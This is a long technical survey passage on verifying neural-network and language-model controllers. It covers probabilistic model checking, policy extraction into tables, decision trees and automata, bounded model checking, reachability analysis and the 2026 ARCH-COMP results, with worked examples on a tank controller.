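In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended COOL-MC to controllers that are language models. The tool describes each state to the model in a prompt and extracts an action from the answer. They tested five open models with at most about 7 billion parameters on three tasks, in which a taxi must not run out of fuel, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with holes in the ice, and a trader must not go bankrupt.

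| Event to avoid | Probability with the language models | Reachable states | Time | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 0 for two, 1 for three | 6 to 11 | 5 to 34 s | 0 (252 states) |
| Agent falls into water | 0 for one, 0.96 to 0.98 for four | 4 to 17 | 0.5 to 15,276 s | 0.18 (14 states) |
| Trader goes bankrupt | 0 for three, 0.15 for one | 48 to 691 | 8 to 678 s | 0 (130 states) |

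One trading check, which used DeepSeek-R1, is missing from the last row because it hit the five-hour time limit. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the frozen lake, it took 15,276 seconds for 17 states, about 15 minutes per state. The checks of the trained networks took at most 5 seconds each. So almost all the time went on generating answers rather than on model checking.

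Mistral, the only model that never fell into the water, reached only four states. The goal is six moves from the start, so any path to it passes through more than four states, and Mistral never reaches it. The proof that Mistral never falls in is correct, but the controller fails at its task. The numbers match an agent that always tries to move up and so slides back and forth along the top row, which has no holes.

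Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each prompt always produced the same answer. A user who runs the same model with random sampling has a different controller, for which any action with a probability above 0 counts as possible. The software they used to run the models didn't provide the probabilities needed to check that version. Larger and newer models might choose much better actions than these five.

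### Ordering blood platelets

In the 2026 COOL-MC study, Gross checked a network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within about five days, demand varies randomly, and the network can't order at weekends. The model tracks the day, the pending order and how many units of each age are in stock. It has 1,684,220 states if every permitted order is possible. The trained network reaches only 5,209 of them, about 0.3 per cent, with 41,987 transitions between them. Gross gives no running times.

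The probability that the blood bank runs out within 100 days is 2.9 per cent. This is 200 steps in the model, which uses one step for each day's order and one for its demand. About half of that risk comes from runs in which the stock falls to zero without first dropping below five units, which would give staff no warning.

The stock can't exceed 30 units, and demand can reach 20 units a day, so two busy weekend days can empty any stock. The claim "the stock never runs out" is therefore false for every ordering policy, and a yes-or-no check of it can't distinguish one policy from another. But the best policy runs out with a probability of only about 3 in 10 billion, and the trained network's risk is roughly 90 million times as high.

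Gross also studied which order sizes the network can ever choose. For each size, Storm computed the expected number of steps until the network first chooses it. For an order of 19 units, this was about 400 million steps, or more than half a million years. The network can place this order, but a simulation of realistic length would be unlikely to show it.

The expected time was infinite for a few sizes (seven in one passage, six in another), and Gross concludes that the network never chooses them. But the expected time is infinite whenever there is any chance the order never comes, even if it comes on most runs. To prove that the network never orders 30 units, we have to show that the probability of F (order = 30) is 0.

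### Controllers whose weights a language model writes

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had two language models write the weights of small networks instead of training them. This is possible because a few ReLUs can express an exact rule. For example, ReLU(x − 7) − ReLU(x − 8) is 1 when the whole number x is at least 8 and 0 otherwise. COOL-MC and Storm checked each network. If a network failed, the language model received the computed probability and a sample of the network's decisions, then revised the weights.

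The full plant models had between 17 and 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, the first network achieved the best possible probability of completing its task. Gross reports how many calls to the language models each run needed, but not how long the checks took.

In another experiment, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network satisfied this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. After the language model revised the weights using a list of optimal actions, the new network chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of the states but satisfied the requirement with probability 0. One round of feedback from Storm fixed this.

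The percentages can mislead because they count every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches, where even thousands of bad decisions have no effect. A single bad decision on the taxi's usual route can break the requirement. The probability of 0 also has two possible causes. The formula uses strong until, so it fails if the fuel runs low with a passenger on board or if the taxi never completes both jobs.

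To allow for numerical error, Gross accepted any probability within 0.0001 of the best possible value. A network that broke the fuel rule on one run in 20,000 could therefore pass. A search of every reachable state would prove that the network never breaks the rule if it found no state in which the taxi has a passenger and fewer than 4 units of fuel.

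## Checking a simpler policy extracted from the network

The searches in the previous section ran the network once in every reachable state, so they need a finite number of states. A plant with real-valued positions and speeds has infinitely many, and proving what a network does across whole regions of them is slow. Some researchers therefore build a simpler policy that imitates the network, and check the loop after replacing the network with this policy. It can be a table with one action per region, a decision tree or, for a network with memory, a finite automaton. This makes the check much easier, but the result applies to the simpler policy and not necessarily to the network.

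### A table with one action per box

Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, check LTL formulas with such a table. They divide the state space into boxes of equal size and treat each box as one state of a transition system. Starting from an initial box, their program does the following:

1. It picks five random states in the box and runs the network on each. If at least four of the five actions agree, the whole box gets that action. Otherwise the program draws five new states. If actions are real numbers, such as forces, the box gets the average of the five.
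2. It applies the action to the whole box and computes the smallest and largest value that each state variable can have one step later. It widens the resulting region until it consists of whole boxes, and all of these become successors.
3. If a fact in the formula is true in only part of a successor box, it replaces the box with two copies, one where the fact is true and one where it is false. Both copies keep the same predecessors and successors.
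4. It repeats these steps for every successor it hasn't visited yet.

The Spot library then checks the formula with the automata method. Nearly all the time goes on building the transition system.

In the earlier section on models, each cell permitted every action that the network selects anywhere in it, whereas this table keeps only one action per box. For example, one box might hold the tank's levels 6, 7 and 8, where the network idles at 6 and 7 and boosts at 8. If the program draws the three levels with equal probability, the vote eventually settles on "idle" with 91 per cent probability and on "boost" with 9 per cent, so two extractions from the same network can produce different tables.

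Jin and colleagues tested the method on four control problems:

| System | Claim | Boxes | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | The angle stays between −90 and 90 degrees | 728 | 5 s | proved |
| Pendulum | Whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity is eventually positive | 728 | 6 s | not proved |
| Mountain car | Whenever the car is at position 0.2, its velocity is above 0.01 | 1.2 million | 2,687 s | proved |
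| Mountain car | The car eventually passes position 0.5 | 1.2 million | 2,691 s | proved |
| Tora | All four state variables stay between −2 and 2 | 1.0 million | 2,731 s | proved for 24 steps |
| Four-car platoon | The cars never collide | 9,721 | 154 s | proved |

In the mountain-car problem, a car has to drive out of a valley. In Tora, the controller should bring a cart on springs with a rotating arm to rest. Each check starts from a single small box, which for the mountain car is only 0.0001 wide in both position and velocity.

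The amount of computation depends on how many boxes the loop can reach. The platoon has seven state variables but reaches fewer than 10,000 boxes, while Tora has four and reached the limit of a million that Jin and colleagues set. The Tora search was therefore unfinished, so it provides no guarantee after step 24.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failure of the second pendulum formula to the widening in step 2, which adds runs that the pendulum can't perform. In the tank example, a pump from the box of levels 3, 4 and 5 leads to levels 4 to 7, so the box is one of its own successors. The model therefore contains a run that stays in the box forever, and F (x ≥ 6) fails. The formula is true of the real tank because every pump raises the level by at least 1. Such extra loops are a particular problem for "eventually" claims, since extra runs break a "never" claim only if they reach something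 forbidden.

The mountain-car formula about position 0.2 is weaker than it looks because it only constrains runs in which the car is at exactly 0.2 at some step. The car's position changes in jumps, so a run can pass 0.2 without ever being exactly there. A range of positions would have been a better condition.

### Which loop the proof covers

Jin and colleagues argue that their results are sound because the transition system preserves all the original paths and only adds more, so an LTL property proved on it also holds in the original control system. The argument is correct for the loop driven by the table, because steps 2 and 3 only add behaviour, but not for the loop driven by the network, because the vote in step 1 discards every action that loses it. The heading of their results table describes the systems more accurately, as "driven by extracted policies".

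Suppose the tank started at level 8 instead of 4. The network would boost immediately and lift the level to 10 or 11, which violates both G ¬boost and G (x ≤ 8). Suppose also that the vote chose "idle" for the box covering levels 6–8. In the table's loop, idling in this box leads to levels 5–8, and pumping at levels 3–5 leads to levels 4–7. The checker finds no boost and no level above 8, so it reports that both formulas hold, which is true of the table but not of the network.

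The vote is most likely to remove rare actions, which are often the ones a safety check is meant to find. If the network selects an action in a tenth of a box, that action has about one chance in 2,000 of becoming the box's action. Averaging can also produce an action that the network never takes. If the network avoids an obstacle by steering hard left in one half of a box and hard right in the other, the average may be straight ahead.

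Jin and colleagues defend the assumption of one action per box by arguing that a well-trained network should respond the same way to similar states, and that later actions can make up for one that isn't optimal. The second argument concerns average performance, whereas a single forbidden action violates a "never" claim. They also found that over 500 episodes the tables earned about as much reward as the networks, and slightly more on the mountain car and Tora, but two policies can earn similar rewards with different actions.

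ReachNN* computes reachable states for the control loop with the network itself, while the extraction method checks the simpler policy, so the two tools prove different claims. In the reported comparison, ReachNN* returned "unknown" on four of six test cases. The extraction method gave a proof on all six, in times that hardly depended on the network's size.

A proof covers only the model, as Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) also stress in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. When the model contains an extracted policy, it may misrepresent the network as well as the plant.

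A proof about the extracted policy carries over to the network if the network selects the same action in every state that the system can reach under the extracted policy. The system then starts in the same states and takes the same steps under either controller, so its runs are the same. Checking this agreement requires examining the network's choice in single states rather than over whole runs, but testing a sample of states can't prove it.

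### Decision trees

A decision tree picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each usually on one state variable. The tree for the tank needs only two tests. It pumps if x ≤ 5, idles if 5 < x ≤ 7, and boosts if x > 7. It chooses the same action as the network at every whole-number level, so any proof about the tree also holds for the network. Larger networks rarely have an exact copy this small.

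Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm called VIPER for extracting trees:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the actions it selects.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree visits.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

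The tree needs step 3 because its mistakes lead to states that the network never visited, and it has to learn how to recover from them. VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with a perfect score and 769 nodes (questions and final actions). A method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

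Small trees are easy to check. For a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 31 nodes. Both the tree and the original network had perfect scores over 50 test games. They then used Z3, a solver for logical formulas that include arithmetic, to look for a way the tree could lose. Z3 found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Adding a question to the top of the tree fixed the fault, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. In both cases, Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

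The original network didn't lose from that starting position, so the extraction had introduced a fault. Bastani and colleagues say in a footnote that they can't tell whether the network loses from other starting positions. The proof covers only the repaired tree, so it doesn't show whether the network is correct.

They also extracted a tree with one question and two actions for the cart-pole problem, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion.

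König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a tree can pass a ten-step check and still fail later. They trained six cart-pole trees of their own, three with VIPER and three with a method that trains trees directly, and selected all six for their high scores. All six passed the ten-step check, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps. They found that two of the VIPER trees did fail before step 200. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a thousand test episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of exposing the fault.

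In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used simulation to check whether results for decision trees also held for the original networks. The networks controlled teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while they look for targets on a grid. For a team of five, the trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of decisions. The model checker PRISM calculated a collision probability of 0.3 per cent for a model based on the trees. In 10,000 simulated episodes with the original networks, the collision rate was 0.2 per cent.

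Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound on the network's risk:

network's risk ≤ tree's risk + (steps per episode) × (rate of disagreement)

With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1 per cent, the right-hand side is about 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information, as they acknowledge. At that rate, the tree will differ from its network about four times in a typical 200-step episode, and in the worst case any of those differences could cause a collision. The bound on the added risk would fall below one percentage point only if the policies agreed on more than 99.995 per cent of decisions.

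Only 7 per cent of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two grid squares, which helps explain why the two collision rates were so close. But the evidence about the networks comes from the simulations, which would have given the same estimate without the trees. Farooq and Iqbal state that they verify an abstraction and not the networks themselves.

### Automata for networks with memory

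The hidden state of a recurrent network can take too many values to search exhaustively, so we need a small, finite set of memory states. A finite-state controller has such a set, a rule for choosing an action from the current memory state and observation, and a rule for updating the memory.

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract a simpler policy by inserting a narrow layer into the network. (A POMDP, a partially observable Markov decision process, is a probabilistic model in which the controller sees only part of the state.) The layer has B units that each output −1, 0 or 1, so it has at most 3^B possible outputs. Each output that occurs in simulated runs becomes a memory state of the simpler policy. The transitions between memory states come from the same runs, and the probability of each action comes from the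 network.

They then combine the controller with the plant and check the result with PRISM. If the requirement fails, they look at the states responsible for the failure. If the actions in those states are nearly random, the network probably needs more training, so they retrain it on examples that start there. If the actions are definite, they allow the controller more memory states. In one small example, the controller couldn't tell three states apart. It reached its goal with a probability of only one third when it had one memory state, but met the required probability of at least 0.9 when it had two.

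In their largest test, an agent had to reach a target area while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles, in a model with 160,000 states. The extracted controller succeeded with a probability of 0.98 and needed only nine memory states. The whole procedure took a little over two hours. An existing tool for such models ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this work with two more extraction methods, which also match the network's decisions on sampled runs as closely as possible.

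### Testing each counterexample on the network

Extraction and checking can also alternate, with every counterexample tested on the network itself. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) do this in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* for recurrent networks that accept or reject finite sequences of symbols. They check whether the network ever accepts a sequence that a given specification forbids.

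1. A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen sequences and builds a small automaton that matches the answers so far.
2. A model checker looks for a forbidden sequence that the automaton accepts.
3. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. If not, L* uses the sequence to correct the automaton.
4. If there is none, the program compares the network with the automaton on random sequences. If the network accepts one that the automaton rejects, L* corrects the automaton and the search continues. Otherwise the program reports that the property is satisfied.

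A reported violation is certain, because the network itself has produced it. With the settings Khmelnitsky and colleagues used, a reported pass means only that, with at least 99.95 per cent confidence, the network accepts a forbidden sequence with a probability below 0.05 per cent. That probability is for sequences drawn from the program's own random distribution, so the method can't prove that the network never accepts a forbidden one.

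They compared it with two simpler methods on 138 specifications for 30 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per check:

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate extraction and checking | 109 | 21 s | 11 |
| Extract a full automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Test random sequences | 122 | 92 s | 111 |

Random testing found the most violations, but it took longer and its counterexamples were ten times as long. Full extraction did badly because it spends time on network behaviour that is irrelevant to the property. Its automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the alternating method.

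The automaton can also reveal a family of violations. In one case the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e. The first four symbols formed a loop in the automaton, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated them up to 100 times, and the network accepted all the resulting forbidden sequences. They found such loops for 81 of the 109 violations.

These networks classify sequences and don't control a plant. Khmelnitsky and colleagues left closed loops to future work, but someone checking an extracted controller can still use the test in step 3 by replaying the counterexample with the original network in the loop.

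### Hidden-state size and deployment

Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that extracting automata works only for small recurrent networks, because the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. For example, rounding each number in a 64-number hidden state to one of three values gives 3⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁰.

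They criticize later work led by Carr. In the 2020 method, the exponent is the width of the inserted layer, which the user chooses, and the method counts only outputs that occur in the recorded runs. The controllers in that study never needed more than 16 memory states. But a narrow layer can discard information that affects the network's actions, so a small automaton may imitate the network less accurately. The test problems were also grids and mazes with at most 256 different observations, far fewer than a camera can produce.

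Marzari and Marchesini propose estimating how often a recurrent network would take an undesired action. Their method fixes an observation, samples hidden states, and uses a trained classifier to discard those the network is unlikely to reach. The estimate has a stated margin of error and confidence level. It applies to the network itself, but even an estimate of zero wouldn't prove that the action never occurs.

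Another way to close the gap between the two policies is to deploy the extracted policy instead of the network. Carr and colleagues do this. Their procedure outputs a finite-state controller and uses the network only to find it. A proof about the controller then covers what runs in the loop, no matter how closely the controller imitates the network. Bak and Tran follow the same reasoning when they suggest that aircraft could use the rounded version of the ACAS Xu networks.

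The results of Jin and colleagues also hold under this reply, provided that the deployed table is the one they checked and not one from another round of sampling. For the tank, a table that idles at levels 6 to 8 would be a better controller than the network, because the network boosts at level 8.

The extracted policy still has to perform well and fit on the hardware. A table can be too large, as with ACAS Xu. Trees are more compact but can perform somewhat worse than the network. On a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

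A tree that will itself be the controller doesn't need to imitate a network. König and colleagues train trees directly and use failed checks to improve them. They trace each violation, or counterexample, back to earlier states, start half of the new training episodes there, and check the retrained tree again. On a version of the mountain-car problem with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs produced a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every starting position. The same retraining without the counterexamples produced a proof in 46.

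Cart-pole was harder. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200, and the checker ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The retrained trees also performed worse, averaging 423 out of 500 instead of 496. König and colleagues think this is probably because the retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

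## Searching for violations up to a fixed number of steps

The ten-step proofs for the cart-pole trees covered only the start of each run. The same kind of check, called bounded model checking, also works on the original network, even if the plant has infinitely many states. The user chooses a depth k, writes one formula that describes every run of k steps, and uses a solver to check whether any of those runs violates the property. If the formula describes the model exactly, any violation the solver finds is a real run of the model. If there is none, the controller is safe for k steps but may still fail at step k + 1.

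### Writing the formula

For a claim of the form G ¬bad, the formula is

init(s₀) ∧ step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

The first part requires s₀ to be an initial state. The middle parts require each state to be a possible successor of the one before, and the bracket requires a violation at some step. In a control loop, each step contains one copy of the network and one copy of the plant. To find out whether the tank can reach level 7, the solver looks for numbers that satisfy these conditions:

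- x₀ = 4
- aᵢ = network(xᵢ), for every i from 0 to k − 1
- dᵢ = 0 or dᵢ = 1, for every i from 0 to k − 1
- xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + aᵢ − dᵢ, for every i from 0 to k − 1
- xᵢ = 7, for at least one i from 0 to k

The copies of the network share their weights, but each has its own input and output. Checking "never boost" requires k + 1 copies, because the last one must compute the action at xₖ.

Users normally start at depth 0 and increase k by one each time, so the first violation they find has the fewest possible steps.

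| Depth | Levels possible at that step | Can the level be 7? | Can the network boost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | no | no |
| 1 | 5, 6 | no | no |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | yes | no |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 | yes | no |

At depth 2 the solver finds a violation of "never level 7" with d₀ = 1 and d₁ = 0, which gives the run 4, 5, 7. The formula for a boost has no solution at any depth.

For an "eventually" claim, the formula must also require the run to form a lasso, meaning its last state can step back to an earlier state or to itself. The run 4, 5, 7 meets this condition and refutes F (x = 6) at depth 2. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003) point out in *Bounded Model Checking* that a "never" claim does not need this loop condition.

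Bounded model checking comes from hardware design. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) introduced it in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* as an alternative to binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which store sets of states as graphs and can grow too large for a computer's memory. They translated the bounded problem into a formula of true-or-false variables and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make such a formula true. In one test, they checked each output bit of a 16-bit multiplier separately. For the eighth bit, the official version of the BDD-based checker SMV had not finished after 17 hours, an improved version took 29 minutes, and bounded model checking took 7 seconds with the fastest solver they tried.

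### What the solver does, and why depth is expensive

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds arithmetic to a SAT solver, which handles only true and false, so that it can reason about the numbers a network computes. Its SAT part chooses a case for every ReLU (active or inactive) and for every other decision in the formula. Its arithmetic part then checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a common solution. If they don't, it returns a set of conflicting choices, and the SAT part never tries that combination again.

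A mixed-integer solver represents the same cases by binary variables. The tank needs six per step:

- Two are for the network's ReLUs, encoded as in the one-step check.
- Three are for the choice of action. Exactly one of them is 1, and the score of that action must be at least as high as the other two. (At a tie this permits either action, which can only add behaviour.)
- One is for the demand.

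That makes 12 binary variables at depth 2 and 600 at depth 100. The formula's length grows in proportion to k, but for a network with n ReLUs, the worst-case number of cases grows exponentially, from 2ⁿ in one step to 2ⁿᵏ in k steps. The range of possible inputs also tends to widen with depth, so fewer ReLUs are stable and the solver has to split more.

Solving time can grow steeply with depth, even without a network. In 1999, Biere and colleagues checked a circuit that shares one resource among 15 users. Their two solvers took 1 and 27 seconds at depth 5, and 168 and 1,992 seconds at depth 10. In a 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues reported that bounded model checking typically beat BDDs on hardware up to a depth of about 60 to 80.

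### When a bounded search is also a proof

For the tank, depth 2 happens to be enough to prove "never boost". The loop can only reach levels 4, 5, 6 and 7, and all of them have appeared by step 2. If the network boosted at any of them, the search would already have found it.

The completeness threshold is the smallest depth at which finding no violation proves the property. For an invariant on a finite model, it is the fewest steps within which every reachable state can be reached. The bounded search doesn't compute this number. We know it for the tank only because we have already listed the reachable levels.

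To confirm that k steps are enough, a solver must show that for every state reachable in k + 1 steps there is a shorter path to the same state. An ordinary SAT solver cannot handle this combination of "for every" and "there is". It is easier to find the longest run that never repeats a state. The user requires all states in the run to differ and increases the depth until there is no solution. In the tank, the longest such run has three steps (for example 4, 5, 7, 6), so a search to depth 3 is certainly enough.

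This estimate is never too low, because a shortest path doesn't repeat states, but it can be much too high. Biere and colleagues give the example of a system in which every state can step to every other. Any state can be reached in one step, but a run that never repeats a state can pass through all of them.

With continuous states, there may be no threshold. Suppose the tank's level could be any real number and each step halved its distance to 6. Starting from 4, the level would be 5, then 5.5, then 5.75, and it would never repeat. A search for a level of 5.99 or more would first succeed at depth 8. The level would always stay below 6, but no bounded search would prove it, because every further step produces a level that the search hasn't covered.

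Hosseini and colleagues prove that the unbounded problem is undecidable in general for loops with neural networks and real-valued states, although each bounded version is decidable. So no program can calculate a sufficient search depth for every such loop, because searching to that depth would decide the unbounded problem.

### Bounds and exact encodings over time

Hosseini and colleagues offer two ways to check a bounded formula, which covers only a fixed number of steps. Both test whether a linear inequality holds after exactly t steps, and any bounded formula combines such tests with "and", "or" and "not".

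The first, bound propagation through time, applies interval arithmetic (or a tighter relative of it) to the whole loop. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for each part of the plant's state and the network's memory. It passes these ranges through the network and the plant to get the ranges one step later, then repeats. There is no search over cases, so each further step costs about the same as the last. But the ranges can become far too wide, as they do for the tank:

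| Step | Actual levels | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 to 4 |
| 1 | 5, 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 4 to 8 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 to 11 |

When the level is between 5 and 6, the network may pump or idle. The network pumps at the lowest level and idles at the highest, but the interval method also allows idling at the lowest and pumping at the highest. It therefore proves x ≤ 8 for the first two steps and returns "unknown" for the third. It never returns a violation, because its ranges over-approximate the loop.

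The second method, recursive mixed-integer linear programming, is exact. The program builds the constraints for step t by adding one more copy of the loop to those for step t − 1. For the tank, the solver finds that the highest possible level at step 3 is 7, so x ≤ 8 holds there.

Hosseini and colleagues combine the two by using the ranges to simplify the exact problem, a technique called adaptive splitting. They illustrate it with the small recurrent network from the section on models, whose memory value z stays at 0 although interval arithmetic raises its upper limit by 1 at each step. The two claims to prove are that z ≤ 2 after two steps and after three. Bound propagation proves the first claim but leaves the second undecided. Its ranges also show that the sum of the network's two inputs is never negative, so the ReLU applied to that sum changes nothing and the encoding can drop it. The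 exact method then has two ReLUs per step instead of three, and it proves both claims.

They measured the benefit on a simulated lunar lander. Wind makes the lander's motion uncertain, and a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units controls the engines. Each query tests whether the lander's angle is within a given limit after exactly t steps. The table gives times in seconds for a limit of 6 degrees. RNSVerify, an earlier tool by Akintunde and colleagues, unrolls the recurrent network into one large network without memory. The second method, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, is the recursive encoding without bound propagation.

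| Step t | RNSVerify | Recursive encoding alone | With bounds and adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Bound propagation alone settled seven of the 30 queries (ten steps with three limits each), all within the first three steps. In Hosseini and colleagues' results, the new method was between 1.3 and 4.1 times as fast as the recursive encoding from step 4 onwards, which is less than the roughly tenfold gain they describe at larger depths.

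To show that the angle stays within 6 degrees for all ten steps, a user must run all ten queries, which took about 18 minutes in total. The standard version of this simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second of flight.

Bounded formulas can also be nested, as in another test where two or four agents move among landmarks. One formula requires the first agent to reach a landmark within t steps and stay there for t steps. The other requires that, from every step up to t, the agent is at a landmark at some point within the next t steps. The study reports that the first formula holds and the second fails. This can't be right, because any run that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, so the labels are probably swapped. The solving time in this test grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

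### Reachable sets in continuous time

Many plants follow differential equations and keep moving between one action and the next. A check at the control steps alone can miss a limit exceeded in between, as Bak and Tran's once-a-second check of ACAS Xu could. Reachability tools avoid this by computing sets that enclose the plant's state at every moment:

1. Start with the set of initial states.
2. Compute a set that contains every action the network can choose for those states.
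3. Follow the differential equations for one control period and enclose all the states the plant can pass through.
4. Take the set at the end of the period and repeat from step 2 until the time limit.

If none of the enclosures overlaps the unsafe region, the controller is safe up to the time limit.

The shape of the sets matters because separate ranges for each variable lose the connection between state and action. Suppose a controller adds 6 − x units to a tank whose level x is between 4 and 5. The new level is always 6, but interval arithmetic adds a level of 4 to 5 to an action of 1 to 2 and gets 5 to 7. If the tool instead writes the level as 4.5 + 0.5e and the action as 1.5 − 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, the terms in e cancel and it gets exactly 6.

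Zonotopes are sets written in this linear way. Taylor models use polynomials plus an interval that covers the error. NNV uses star sets, which add linear constraints on variables such as e. The original Verisig rewrites a network with smooth activation functions as a system of differential equations, so that an existing tool for such systems can analyse the whole loop. POLAR passes Taylor models through the network as well as the plant.

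When the enclosures are still too wide, most tools split the initial set, much as the methods in the section on models split cells.

### Formulas with time limits

Signal temporal logic (STL) is similar to LTL but describes real-valued quantities in continuous time, and its operators have time intervals. For example, G₍₈,₁₀₎ (|angle| ≤ 0.001) requires a pole to stay almost exactly upright from second 8 to second 10. A formula is bounded if all its intervals are finite, and a finite part of the run is then enough to determine whether it holds.

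Reachability tools can prove a bounded "always" claim by checking that every enclosure in the interval lies within the limit. "Eventually" is harder because different runs may reach the target at different times. In the tank example, every run reaches a level of at least 6 within two steps. But the possible levels are 5 and 6 after one step, and 5, 6 and 7 after two, so there is no single step at which all runs are at 6 or above. A tool that looks for such a step fails to prove the claim. Bounded model checking proves it by showing that no two-step run stays below 6.

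STL also gives each run a robustness value, which measures how narrowly the run satisfies a formula. For the requirement that x ≤ 8 throughout a period, this value is the smallest difference 8 − x in that period. It is 2 for the tank's run under constant demand and 1 for a run that peaks at level 7. A negative value means the run violates the formula.

Falsification tools vary the inputs to make the robustness as low as possible. If it falls below zero, they have found a violation. If it stays positive, as it would for the tank, the search has not proved that there is no violation. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) applies this approach to a neural network that controls a levitating magnet. The method learns a model of the system, then uses optimal control to construct an input that should violate the formula. Because the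 method involves chance, it was run ten times on each formula. The paper compares the results with those of eight other tools, whose figures come from a 2024 competition report and not from new runs.

### The 2026 competition

That competition, ARCH-COMP, has a separate category for proving claims about control loops with neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools tried 12 benchmark problems on the same hardware. The table shows some of the results for the three tools that attempted the most problems.

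| Claim | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| A double pendulum stays within limits for 1 s | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| An aeroplane stays within limits for 2 s | violated | violated | violated |
| A robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 s (standard training) | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
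| The same claim (robust training) | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| A quadrotor settles at its target altitude within 5 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| A docking spacecraft obeys a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | no result | unknown |

The two robot controllers have networks of the same size. Their developers trained the second on whole sets of states instead of single states, which made CORA's proof about 180 times as fast. So a controller's training, as well as its size, affects how hard it is to verify.

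Although the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, no tool has solved the docking problem as stated. The plant and controller are fairly simple, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove the claim only when the range of initial speeds was halved.

Cart-pole is also difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the claim covers 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only with each initial range shrunk to 40 per cent of its width.

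Small differences in the model changed some verdicts. The fourth tool, immrax, lets the network adjust its action continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each action until the next control step. Immrax found a violation on a single pendulum, although the other three tools had proved the claim for the original timing.

A tool can miss violations if it fixes a choice that the model should leave open, as an aircraft benchmark shows. The aircraft descends towards another one about 130 feet below it, and a network advises the pilot to climb or descend. The claim is that they stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps, whatever acceleration the pilot chooses within the permitted range. The tools simplified this by using one rule to choose the acceleration at every step. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, they proved the claim for a pilot who always chose the middle value,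 but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation for a pilot who always chose the value that brought the aircraft closer together. The claim held under both rules only at 19.5 feet per second, and that result doesn't cover a pilot who varies the acceleration from step to step.

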